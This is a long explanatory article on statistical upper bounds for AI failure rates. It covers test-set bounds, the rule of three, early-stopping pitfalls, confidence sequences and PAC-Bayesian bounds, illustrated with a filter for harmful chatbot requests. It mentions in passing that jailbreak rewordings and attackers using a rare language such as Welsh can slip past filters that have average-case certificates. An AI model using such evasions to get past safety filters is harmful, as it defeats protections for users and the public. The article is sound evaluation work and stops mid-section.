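# Statistical guarantees on the failure rate of AI models: test-set bounds, PAC-Bayesian bounds and the conditions under which they fail

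## What a guarantee on a failure rate says and assumes

A statistical guarantee on the failure rate of an AI model is an upper limit on how often the model fails, together with a confidence level for the method that produced the limit. An evaluator runs the model on a finite set of cases, counts the failures, and uses the count to compute a limit on the failure rate across all the cases that could have come up. Researchers first developed the theory for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes such as spam and not spam. They now also apply it to language models, agents that act over many steps, and the filters that companies put around both.

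*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) finds that the EU AI Act, the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST and the Council of Europe's convention on AI all call for evidence of safety before deployment, but none sets an acceptable failure rate. Aviation rules allow a function such as flight control a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. Levy and Perl want an authority to set an acceptable rate for AI systems too, and a statistical test to check each system against it.

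Suppose a filter is meant to block harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. Its developer tests it on 3,000 requests that human labellers have marked as harmful, and 15 get through, a failure rate of 0.5% on these requests. But the developer wants to know how often the filter fails on harmful requests in general, including those nobody has typed yet.

### Loss, risk and the general form

Each request gets a *loss*, a number that scores one output. For a failure rate, the loss is 1 if the filter lets the request through and 0 if the filter blocks it. The average loss on the 3,000 requests is the *empirical risk*, here 0.5%. The average over the whole distribution that produces harmful requests is the *true risk*, and with a loss of 0 or 1 it equals the true failure rate. Nobody can observe the true risk directly. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford,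 2005) calls the true and empirical risk the true and empirical error, while *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) calls them the population loss and training loss.

People who report benchmark scores often don't say whether the score describes only the benchmark or something wider. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of a longer publication on evaluation statistics, separates benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the broader universe of similar questions). On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy were wider than those for benchmark accuracy, because they also cover the chance involved in which questions were included. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A guarantee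 on true risk concerns the wider population, so it must account for this extra uncertainty.

These guarantees connect the sample to the population by assuming that the cases are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from one unchanging distribution. Langford calls independent draws the "only unverifiable assumption" of the theory and adds that the strength of every result depends on it. In Langford's weather-forecasting example, the assumption is never perfectly true but is reasonable for well-separated days. A set of harmful requests can also violate it. If 500 of the 3,000 requests are rewordings of one jailbreak (a prompt that tricks a model out of its refusals), the filter will probably block nearly all of them or miss nearly all of them, so the sample provides much less evidence than 3,000 independent requests would.

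Now let S be the sample, R the true risk of the model, and δ (delta) the *failure level*, a small probability that the tester picks in advance. The guarantee has the form

Pr over draws of S [ R ≤ B(S, δ) ] ≥ 1 − δ

where B is a rule that turns the sample into a number. In words: with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the true risk is at most the bound. At δ = 5% the confidence is 95%. For 15 failures in 3,000, the Clopper-Pearson bound, the exact rule for a plain test set, comes to about 0.77%. The developer can then issue a certificate: true failure rate at most 0.77%, with 95% confidence.

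The two percentages in that certificate mean different things and are easy to confuse. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies learned by trial and error, separates the confidence level from the reliability threshold, the highest failure rate that someone is willing to deploy. It calls a 5% threshold "95% reliability", which is unrelated to 95% confidence despite looking similar. Notation adds to the confusion, because δ is the acceptable failure rate in Levy and Perl's framework but the chance that the bound is false in most of the literature on these bounds.

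### What is random and what is fixed

The filter is fixed, so its true risk is an unknown constant. The developer computes the bound from a random sample, so the bound is random. Another 3,000 requests might have produced 9 or 22 failures, and therefore a different bound. Some samples make the filter look safer than it is, and the failure level allows for them. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model that does harm on one prompt in 1,000 still has about a 5% chance of doing no harm on about 2,995 prompts.

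Many AI systems behave randomly. A language model that samples its words may refuse a request on one run and comply on the next. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in its testing setup. Each round draws an independent input from a fixed deployment distribution, runs the system on it, and uses a function to score the output 0 or 1. The output can be anything from one reply to a whole session with tool calls, and may depend on chance in the agent or its environment. The scores are still independent draws, and the true risk is now an average over both the inputs and this randomness.

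Ten runs on each of 300 requests are not 3,000 independent cases, because the ten runs share a request. In an example from NIST, a set of language models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks, solving word problems about small tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid. Compared with the logic task, the models were more consistent across runs of the same table problem, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. Extra runs reduce the uncertainty from inconsistency on a single question, but they do very little to reduce that from the choice of questions, which would be the main problem with a narrow set of harmful requests.

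The general form also assumes that the scores are correct. If the labellers marked a harmless request as harmful, letting it through counts as a failure of the filter, so the bound limits how often the filter disagrees with the labellers. Li and colleagues extend the method so that a cheap judge, such as another language model, can replace part, but only part, of the human scoring while the guarantee still holds.

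### Confidence belongs to the procedure

Before anyone draws the sample, a 95% procedure has at least a 95% chance of producing a true bound. Once the developer has calculated a bound of 0.77%, that probability no longer applies, because the true failure rate is either above 0.77% or it isn't. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, use the name "Fundamental Confidence Fallacy" for applying the procedure's 95% to one finished result. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* corrects the same mistake by defining the 95% as how often such intervals would contain the truth over very many studies if all the assumptions behind them were correct. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found a 1999 study that presented a version of the mistake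 as the correct interpretation.

Morey and colleagues show why this distinction matters with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two observations. If the first observation is larger than the second, the procedure reports an interval that contains every number; otherwise it reports an empty interval. It is right half the time, so its confidence is 50%, yet anyone who sees the result knows whether it is right. A similar procedure for failure rates ignores the test data and rolls a twenty-sided die. It certifies a failure rate of 0% on a 1 and "at most 100%" on any other roll. This satisfies the general form with 95% confidence, but for any filter that ever fails, every certificate of 0% is false. Validity alone is therefore a weak property, and a bound also has to make good use of the data.

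Even with a sensible procedure, 95% bounds can be false for far more than 5% of the certified models if most of the submitted models are bad. Suppose a regulator accepts filters with a true failure rate of at most 1% and receives 1,000 bad ones (above 1%) and 10 good ones. The regulator tests each on its own fresh sample and certifies those with a 95% bound of 1% or less. A bad filter can pass only if its bound is false, which happens at most 5% of the time, so on average up to 50 bad filters pass. If 50 do pass, along with all 10 good ones, then 50 of the 60 certified filters (83%) are bad, even though the regulator made no statistical error.

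*An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* does a similar calculation for drug trials. In its example, 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work. Tests at the 5% level wrongly pass 45 of the 900 drugs that don't work and rightly pass 80 of the 100 that do, so 45 of the 125 drugs that pass, or 36%, are false discoveries.

There is a simple ceiling on the damage. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), a study of policies that a computer learns from recorded data, gives it as

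Pr[ bad | certified ] ≤ δ / Pr[ certified ]

In the regulator's pool, about 5.9% of filters get a certificate, so the ceiling is 0.05/0.059, or about 84%, close to the actual 83%. If 90% of submissions passed, the ceiling would be under 6%. A regulator who rarely sees anything pass should therefore be more suspicious of what does pass. In practice, one has to estimate the pass rate, and the estimate is least reliable when the rate is low, which is where it matters. In the study's experiments, the ceiling held in all 24 settings where at least 10% of draws led to a certificate. It failed only in settings where 7% or fewer did, because the estimates of the pass rate there were three to thirteen times too high.

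The figure of 50 in the pool argument assumes that the bad filters have failure rates just above the limit. A filter that lets through 2% of harmful requests would fail on around 60 out of 3,000. To be certified at the 1% limit, it would need about 20 failures or fewer, which practically never happens. So most of the bad filters that get certified exceed the limit only slightly. How reassuring this is depends on how strictly the limit is meant to apply.

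Testing many candidate upgrades can make a harmful release likely, even if each candidate has only a small chance of passing wrongly. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated 100 candidates, each slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and tested each on separate data at the 5% level. Releasing any candidate that passed led to a harmful release 97.5% of the time. Dividing the 5% among the 100 candidates reduced this to 3.0%. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a less strict option, controlling the false discovery rate, which allows some false certificates as long as they make up, on average, no more than a chosen fraction of all certificates issued.

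Attaching a probability to one particular certificate requires a figure for how common good models were before the test. The statistician Arthur Bowley raised this objection in the 1930s, as Morey and colleagues recount, and asked whether the confidence was a "confidence trick". Bayesian statistics assumes a value for the missing figure and produces a *credible interval*, which contains the truth with 95% probability if the assumption is right. The original guarantee is lost, however, because credible intervals do not in general contain the truth at their stated rate over repeated samples, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) note in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*.

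### An average, with no limit for the single case

True risk is an average over requests, so it can be low even if the filter always fails on some kinds of request. Suppose 0.5% of harmful requests are in Welsh, and the filter blocks all harmful requests except these. Its true failure rate is 0.5%, so the certificate of 0.77% is correct, even though anyone can get a harmful request past the filter by writing in Welsh. A separate limit for each request would be more informative, but a similar guarantee has been ruled out for conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Simeone and Romano cite a proof that, without strong assumptions about the data, no such method can guarantee its rate for every individual input, only on average over inputs.

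The difference between average and worst case matters in practice when there are attackers, because they don't draw requests at random. They look for requests that work and send those again. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their proposed tool treats failures as natural random events and does not cover deliberate attacks. That may be acceptable for a braking system, but it is a serious gap for a filter whose purpose is to stop people with bad intentions, unless the 3,000 test requests come from people who were trying to get past it. Even then, the bound applies only to attackers like them.

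If a model receives a million harmful requests a month, even a failure rate of 0.5% means that 5,000 of them succeed. A loss of 0 or 1 also counts a rude joke and a recipe for a nerve agent as one failure each. The bound doesn't show which kinds of failure remain undiscovered, so Li and colleagues bound a different quantity, the probability that the next output contains a type of failure that testing has not yet found.

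Finally, the failure rate is a share of the inputs. The developer tested only harmful requests, so the bound limits the share of harmful requests that get through. The proportion of let-through requests that are harmful also depends on how common harmful requests are in the traffic. If the filter misses 1% of harmful requests and blocks nothing else, about one in 100 of the requests it lets through is harmful when half of all traffic is harmful, and about one in 100,000 when a thousandth of it is.

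*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) describes this problem in a system that watches surgical video and confirms a safety check. The certified rule limited how often the system confirmed the check in videos where the view was insufficient. Under this rule, the system made 5.0 confirmations per 100 test videos, and 2.3 of those were false, because only 21% of the videos showed a sufficient view. It was impossible to directly certify a limit of 30% or lower on the share of confirmations that were false.

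### A model fixed before the data, or chosen with them

The general form is easiest to satisfy when the filter existed before the 3,000 requests came in. Langford describes a game in which a learner commits to a classifier before a verifier draws the examples and computes the bound. If the developer uses the same requests to pick the filter, the chosen filter's failure count partly reflects luck. Suppose 1,000 filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, with unrelated errors. Each should miss about 30 of the 3,000, but the luckiest will miss around 14, and the developer would choose that one.

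Two families of bound deal with this in different ways. A *test-set bound* uses data that played no part in choosing the model. This leaves less data for training, which is a problem when examples are scarce. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) looks at sets of 30 to 60 examples, where holding some back noticeably worsens the model. A *PAC-Bayesian bound* uses the same data to choose the model and to bound its risk. It applies to the average risk of models drawn at random from a distribution (the posterior), and it loosens as the posterior moves away from another distribution (the prior) fixed beforehand.

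Langford's weather example illustrates how using the same data to choose and evaluate a classifier widens the interval for its error rate. A classifier that always predicts "no rain" is wrong on 38 of 100 days. If these are test days, the exact interval for its true error rate at δ = 10% runs from 30% to 47%. If they are training days and the classifier had a prior weight of one tenth, a simpler relative of the PAC-Bayesian bound gives an interval from 26% to 51%.

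Both families depend on conditions that a finished certificate does not show:

- In a PAC-Bayesian bound, the prior must not depend on the data that go into the bound.
- The loss needs a known upper limit, which a failure rate has automatically and many other scores for language models lack.
- In a test-set bound, the test set must have had no influence on the choice of model or prompt.
- The test cases must resemble the ones the model meets in deployment, since the guarantee covers only the distribution that produced the sample.

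## Bounds from a test set used once

Suppose the developer finishes the filter, then collects the 3,000 harmful requests and runs the filter on them once. The filter misses each randomly drawn request with the same unknown probability p, the true failure rate, regardless of what happened on the others. The number of misses therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin. The probability of k or fewer misses in n requests is

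F(k; n, p) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick i requests out of n.

### The exact bound

The Clopper-Pearson bound, which dates from 1934, is the largest failure rate p for which F(k; n, p), the probability of k or fewer misses in n cases, is at least δ. In the example of 15 misses in 3,000, a true rate of 0.6% would produce 15 or fewer misses about 29% of the time, so 0.6% is quite compatible with the result. A rate of 1% would do so only about 0.2% of the time. The probability is 5% at a rate of about 0.77%, which is the bound for δ = 0.05.

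The proof uses the fact that, for a given k, F falls as p rises, because a worse filter is less likely to have few misses. So the bound can lie below the true rate R only if F(k; n, R) is less than δ for the observed k. Only the lowest counts meet this condition, and their total probability is at most δ. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses this argument to certify language models that grade other models' answers. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021) considered Langford's earlier proof more of an intuitive argument and gave a formal one in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*. They call the bound "essentially perfectly tight" because its derivation involves no approximation.

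The bound equals the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution, so most statistics software can compute it in one line. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) uses this form to bound the share of attacks that get through a filter much like the one in the running example.

### No failures, and the rule of three

With no misses at all, F is just (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n blocked requests in a row. Setting this equal to δ gives

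bound = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For 3,000 requests at 95% confidence, the bound is 0.0998%, or about 0.10%. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 5%, so the 95% bound is about 3/n. This approximation is known as the *rule of three*.

Medicine has used this bound for decades. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives the exact formula for small trials in which no patient suffers the side effect of interest. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators expect companies to use 3/n as the upper limit for a side effect that never appeared in the trials. They also want companies to use it to assign a frequency to effects that surface only after the drug goes on sale. This can make a very rare effect look more common than it is, because the limit reflects the size of the trial and may be far above the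 true rate. Similarly, a filter that blocks all 520 prompts of AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, gets a bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, however good it is.

The shortcut applies only to a one-sided 95% bound with zero failures. A two-sided 95% interval usually allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper limit with zero failures is about 3.7/n. With three failures in 3,000 test cases, the observed rate is 0.10%, but the one-sided 95% bound is about 0.26%.

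### Looser bounds, for graded scores

A loss doesn't have to be 0 or 1. A developer might score a full answer to a harmful request as 1, a refusal as 0 and a vague, partly useful answer as 0.3. The total is no longer a binomial count, so the Clopper-Pearson bound doesn't apply. Two looser bounds apply as long as every loss lies between 0 and 1.

The Chernoff bound, which Foong and colleagues state in this form, is the largest p that satisfies

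kl(q, p) ≤ ln(1/δ) / n, where kl(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here q is the empirical risk, and kl measures how far apart two biased coins are, one with bias q and the other with bias p. It is a special case of the KL divergence, a measure of the distance between probability distributions. The Hoeffding bound follows from the Chernoff bound and Pinsker's inequality, which states that kl(q, p) is at least 2(q − p)²:

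p ≤ q + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

At 95% confidence, the three bounds for the filter come out as follows.

| Misses in 3,000 | Clopper-Pearson | Chernoff | Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.26% | 0.31% | 2.3% |
| 15 | 0.77% | 0.88% | 2.7% |

With no misses, the Chernoff bound equals the exact one, and it stays fairly close as misses increase. The Hoeffding bound is much looser for a filter that rarely fails. Its margin of 2.2 percentage points is the same whatever the failure rate, so it has to be wide enough for a rate near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample. To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% from a test with no misses, a developer needs 2,995 requests with the exact bound and about 1.5 million with Hoeffding's.

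For pass/fail results, there is no reason to use anything but the Clopper-Pearson bound. For graded losses, the Chernoff bound is a better default than the Hoeffding bound, which is still used mainly because its simple formula helps in proofs and rough planning.

A developer can also turn graded scores into pass/fail outcomes by picking a threshold in advance, for example by counting any score above 0.2 as a failure. Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025), in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, do something similar to certify image classifiers against small changes to the input. Earlier methods needed around 10,000 noisy copies of each image to give useful results, but theirs needed about 150, partly because pass/fail outcomes allowed them to use Clopper-Pearson. The certificate then covers only how often the score crosses the threshold, not by how much.

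### Why ordinary error bars fail near zero

Most published error bars on language-model evaluations rely on the central limit theorem instead of these bounds. Under this theorem, the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate q plus or minus 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

With zero failures, this formula gives an interval of zero width, which would mean that the filter never fails. With three misses in 3,000, the interval starts below zero, which is impossible for a failure rate. Its upper end is also too low. The one-sided 95% version (with 1.645 in place of 1.96) gives 0.19%, against the exact 0.26%. If the filter's true failure rate is 0.2%, it will have three or fewer misses about 15% of the time, and the bound will be too low each time, although it is supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time. The bell curve is a poor fit when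 only a handful of failures are expected, even in a sample of 3,000.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested intervals based on the central limit theorem (CLT) on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies spread evenly between 0 and 1. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. This average includes middling accuracies, where the normal approximation works well, so it understates the shortfall near 0 and 1. On a real benchmark of 20 tool-use questions, some models' error bars had zero width or extended past 100%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual method is fine with thousands of examples when its assumptions hold, but they worry that evaluations are getting smaller as tasks get harder and labels more expensive. One set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated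 $2 million.

However, they do not recommend Clopper-Pearson as the replacement, because they consider it too conservative, meaning that its intervals are wider than 95% confidence requires. They prefer either the Wilson interval (a better approximation) or a Bayesian interval that treats all failure rates as equally likely beforehand. This is sensible advice for reporting a benchmark score, but a certificate must guarantee that the chance of a false bound never exceeds δ. After a clean run on 3,000 requests, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.090%, and a filter with a true rate just above that has a clean run about 6.7% of the time, which is more than the 5% allowed. The Bayesian upper bound equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for a test with one extra blocked request, so the two are almost identical at this sample size.

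Bounds that assume independent cases are unreliable when the cases are related, whichever formula is used. Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions in related groups, such as several questions about one passage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups reached its stated confidence at every sample size. The other methods they tested, including Clopper-Pearson, fell short at some sample sizes.

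### What the bound needs to know about the model

The proof does not depend on what the filter is. A list of banned words and a neural network with a trillion parameters would have the same bound of 0.77% if each had 15 misses in 3,000. The developer does not need to know how the filter was trained or on what data. In the guardrails that Jawad and colleagues test, a general-purpose language model reads a request and answers BLOCK or ALLOW. Many hosted models do not return the probabilities behind their answers, but the developer can compute the bound without them.

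Everything that affects the filter's decisions, including the system prompt, the threshold and the version of the underlying model, has to be fixed independently of the test requests. If the developer reads the 15 misses, rewrites the prompt and runs the same 3,000 requests again, the binomial distribution does not describe the new count.

Foong and colleagues got better guarantees from the exact test-set bound than from PAC-Bayesian bounds, even in small simulated tasks, where holding data back from training hurts most. Langford argued in 2005 that researchers should switch to the test-set bound when reporting classification results, and his argument is persuasive because the bound requires so little.

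### Planning a test that a good model will pass

A valid bound can be useless if good filters are rarely certified. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate a filter's chance of certification before testing. Suppose certification requires a bound of at most α. The Clopper-Pearson bound meets this requirement exactly when F(k; n, α) ≤ δ. Let k* be the largest number of failures k that satisfies this condition. A filter with true failure rate r then passes with probability F(k*; n, r).

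For 3,000 requests, a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, k* is 20. The filter's chance of passing depends heavily on how far its true rate is below the limit:

| True failure rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 92% |
| 0.7% | 47% |
| 0.8% | 24% |
| 1.0% | 3.5% |

A filter with a true rate of 0.8% should be certified, but it fails the test three times out of four. The chance in the last row is below 5% because failures come in whole numbers, and allowing 21 would raise it slightly above 5%. Bowyer and colleagues object to this conservatism.

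For a tighter limit of 0.1%, a filter tested on 3,000 requests passes only if it misses none. Even a filter with a true miss rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, has at least one miss about 26% of the time and fails. With around 4,750 requests, the test can allow one miss, and the same filter passes 92% of the time. A developer who collects only the minimum number of test cases therefore risks failing the test even with an excellent product.

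Priye and colleagues checked their formula against simulation in 432 settings, and the predicted and simulated pass rates differed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. They then studied gates that accept a prediction only when it looks reliable enough, and that need a separate certificate for each group of cases, such as each tool an agent can use. In their main example, at most 10% of the accepted predictions may be wrong, the true error rate is 5%, and the designer wants an 80% chance of certification. A single group then needs 179 accepted examples. If fifty groups must all have true certificates at once with 95% confidence, each is tested at a failure level of 5%/50, or 0.1%, and needs 450 examples. The requirement grows far more when the true error rate is close to the limit. If it is 9% instead of 5%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples.

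The same trade-off appeared with real models. For a language model that calls software tools, the gate could certify 79% of the traffic when the required accuracy was at least 80%, but only 17% when it was 90%. A more accurate comment moderator kept 97% of its traffic at the 90% target, or 85% when the comments were split into five groups.

In the running example, splitting the 3,000 requests evenly into ten kinds of harm leaves 300 of each. If the model has no failures on one kind, the bound for that kind is about 1.0% taken alone, or about 1.75% if all ten bounds are to hold together. With no failures on the whole set, the developer can claim an overall bound of 0.10% and may be tempted to report only that.

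### Stopping early

All the bounds so far assume that the developer fixed the number of requests in advance, which is often not the case. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, repeatedly sampled a model's answers to a single prompt and plotted the Clopper-Pearson interval as the samples accumulated. The interval jumped at each of the four harmful answers. Between failures the upper limit drifts down, so anyone who watches the plot and stops when the limit is low will make the model look safer than the test justifies.

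Suppose the developer recalculates the bound after every request and stops as soon as it is 1% or lower. That can happen at 299 requests with no misses, at 473 with one, at 628 with two, at 773 with three, and so on. A filter whose true rate is just above 1% has about a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points. If it fails there, it can still pass at a later one. By 773 requests, its chance of having wrongly passed is about 11%, and that chance keeps growing. With unlimited testing, an ordinary 95% bound on any filter that sometimes fails will eventually fall below the true rate.

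Early stopping is harmless in one case, when the developer commits in advance to certifying the model only if it handles 299 requests without a failure. The model then has one chance to pass, and the probability of wrongly certifying it stays under 5%.

For anything more flexible, the developer needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all true at once with probability at least 1 − δ, no matter when or why testing stops. The simplest way to build one is to divide δ among all possible sample sizes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which tests claims about the inner workings of neural networks, gives sample size n a share of 6δ/(π²n²). These shares add up to δ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The bound for sample size n is then an ordinary Hoeffding bound with that share in place of δ.

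This is easy to do but makes the bounds much looser. At 3,000 requests, Hoeffding's margin grows from 2.2 to 5.7 percentage points. The same method applied to Clopper-Pearson raises the bound after a run with no failures from 0.10% to 0.65%. A developer who needs only three planned checks, at 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 requests, can give each a third of δ, and the bound after 3,000 requests with no failures is then 0.14%.

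A betting argument gives better sequences, and *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses it to evaluate a model question by question. To test a candidate failure rate, say 1%, the developer imagines a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on each request that the filter will not fail, at odds that would be fair if the rate were exactly 1%. If the true rate is 1% or higher, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. So once the gambler has $20, the developer can stop testing and conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

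One suitable bet multiplies the money by about 1.007 for every blocked request and by 0.3 for every miss. The money reaches $20 after 426 requests with no misses, or just under 600 with one. These numbers are higher than the 299 and 473 of the invalid procedure because this test allows the developer to check the results along the way. For a filter with a true miss rate of 0.3%, the money reaches $20 after about 880 requests on average. A fixed test of 773 requests would pass the same filter about 80% of the time, but a developer whose filter narrowly failed could not simply continue testing.

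Hsu and Shekhar also let the evaluator choose which question to ask next, using earlier models' results to predict which will be most informative. On some datasets, picking questions at random worked better. Their guarantee covers the average over a fixed set of questions, as does that of *CELEUS* (2026), a similar method in which the only randomness comes from which items the evaluator selects. Such methods avoid running a whole benchmark, but their guarantees cover only what NIST calls benchmark accuracy. To bound the true risk, the evaluator has to bet on fresh draws from the population. The 3,000 requests meet this condition if the developer works through them in the order they were drawn.

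## PAC-Bayesian bounds from the training data

A developer with only 3,000 labelled harmful requests may not want to keep any of them back for testing. With a PAC-Bayesian bound, the developer can train the filter on all 3,000 and then use the same 3,000 to limit its true failure rate. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".)

### A finite list of models

In the earlier example, 1,000 filters each miss 1% of harmful requests. The developer picks the luckiest one, which misses around 14 of the 3,000. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for 14 misses is about 0.73%, which is false because the filter's true miss rate is 1%.

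To fix this, the developer can divide the failure level δ equally among the filters before looking at the data. Each of the 1,000 filters gets δ/1,000, or 0.005%, and at that level the bound for 14 misses is about 1.16%, which is true. Each filter's bound has at most a 0.005% chance of being false, so the chance that any of the 1,000 is false is at most 5%. The developer can therefore choose any filter for any reason after seeing all the results.

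The shares don't have to be equal. The developer can give each filter h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1, and compute its bound at failure level δP(h). This is the *Occam bound*. With the Chernoff bound in place of Clopper-Pearson, it reads

kl(r(h), R(h)) ≤ [ ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ) ] / n, for every h at once

where r(h) is the filter's empirical risk and R(h) its true risk. The number of filters enters only through a logarithm, so a long list costs surprisingly little. If the list had a million equally weighted filters instead of 1,000, the exact bound for 14 misses would rise from 1.16% to about 1.5%.

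This changes the order of events in Langford's game between a learner and a verifier. The learner now sends only the weights in advance, the verifier draws the data and gives them to the learner, the learner picks a model, and the verifier computes the bound (Guan, Farokhi and Zhu, 2025, *A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds*).

A heavily weighted filter gets a tighter bound, but the weights can't all be large, so choosing them amounts to guessing which filters will do well. The Occam bound is named after Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, because people often give simpler models more weight. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any set of weights can count as a preference for simplicity, since one can always invent a code that gives the heaviest models the shortest descriptions.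 They also argue that no choice of weights suits every problem. The bound still holds if the guess is bad, but it can be too loose to use.

### From weights to distributions

The list approach fails for neural networks. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) considers a small network for images of 100 by 100 pixels, with 1,000,100 parameters that can each be +1 or −1, so there are 2^1,000,100 possible networks. If every network gets equal weight and there are 10,000 training images, the Hoeffding version of the Occam bound is far above 100% even for a network that classifies every training image correctly. Such a bound is *vacuous*, because an error rate can never exceed 100%. If the parameters can be any real number, a smooth distribution gives each individual network a weight of zero, and the Occam bound is infinite.

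The PAC-Bayesian approach instead bounds the average risk over a distribution of models. The developer fixes one distribution, the *prior* P, before seeing the data, and chooses another, the *posterior* Q, afterwards. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020) stress in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* that Q doesn't have to follow from P by Bayes' rule, so the developer can choose it in any way.

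In place of ln(1/P(h)), the bound contains the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h)/P(h) ), summed over all models h

For continuous distributions, an integral replaces the sum. The divergence is zero only if Q and P are the same, and infinite if Q gives weight to models that have zero weight under P. If Q puts all its weight on one model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as in the Occam bound. If P is uniform over a list of M models and Q is uniform over K of them, the divergence is ln(M/K). A posterior spread over many good models therefore has a smaller divergence than one concentrated on a single model. A divergence of 50 corresponds to a Q that covers about one part in 5 × 10²¹ of the prior.

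For neural networks, P and Q are usually bell curves over the parameters. If the prior is centred on zero with standard deviation σ, and the posterior has centre m and standard deviation s in each of d directions, then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖m‖²/(2σ²) + (d/2) [ s²/σ² + ln(σ²/s²) − 1 ]

Moving the centre of the distribution can add little to the KL. If each of a million parameters moves by a hundredth of σ and the widths stay the same, the KL is 50. Halving the width for all million parameters adds far more, about 318,000. A posterior that is very narrow in every parameter therefore gives a useless bound, unless the prior was already about as narrow and centred near the same values.

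### The theorem and its proof

Let r(Q) and R(Q) be the averages of the empirical and true risk over models drawn from Q. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every posterior Q satisfies

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n

The lowercase kl compares two failure rates, as in the Chernoff bound, and the uppercase KL compares two distributions over models. The proof has five steps.

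1. **Start with one fixed model.** The quantity n·kl(r(h), R(h)) is large when the empirical risk is far from the true risk. Over repeated samples, the average of e raised to this power (an *exponential moment*) is at most 2√n, as Maurer showed in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004).
2. **Average over the prior.** The same limit holds for every model, so it holds for the average over models drawn from P. Let X be that average for the sample at hand. Because P doesn't depend on the sample, one can swap the order of the two averages, and the mean of X over samples is also at most 2√n.
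3. **Apply Markov's inequality.** A quantity that is never negative has at most a δ chance of exceeding its mean divided by δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, X is at most 2√n/δ.
4. **Change from the prior to the posterior.** For any function φ of the models and any Q, the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^φ under P. The gap between the two sides is itself a KL divergence, between Q and a copy of the prior reweighted by e^φ, so it can't be negative. With φ = n·kl(r(h), R(h)), the average of φ under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ).
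5. **Move the average inside.** Since kl is a convex function, its value at the average risks is no larger than its average value (Jensen's inequality). Dividing by n gives the theorem.

Only step 3 of the proof depends on chance, because an unrepresentative sample could make X too large. X depends on the prior and the sample but not on Q. If X is not too large, steps 4 and 5 follow by arithmetic for every posterior, including one the developer picked by trying thousands on the same data.

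As Rivasplata and colleagues emphasise, the three usual conditions (a prior fixed in advance, a loss between 0 and 1, and i.i.d. data) serve only to control the exponential moment in the first two steps. Dropping any of them requires another way to bound that moment.

### Which form is tighter

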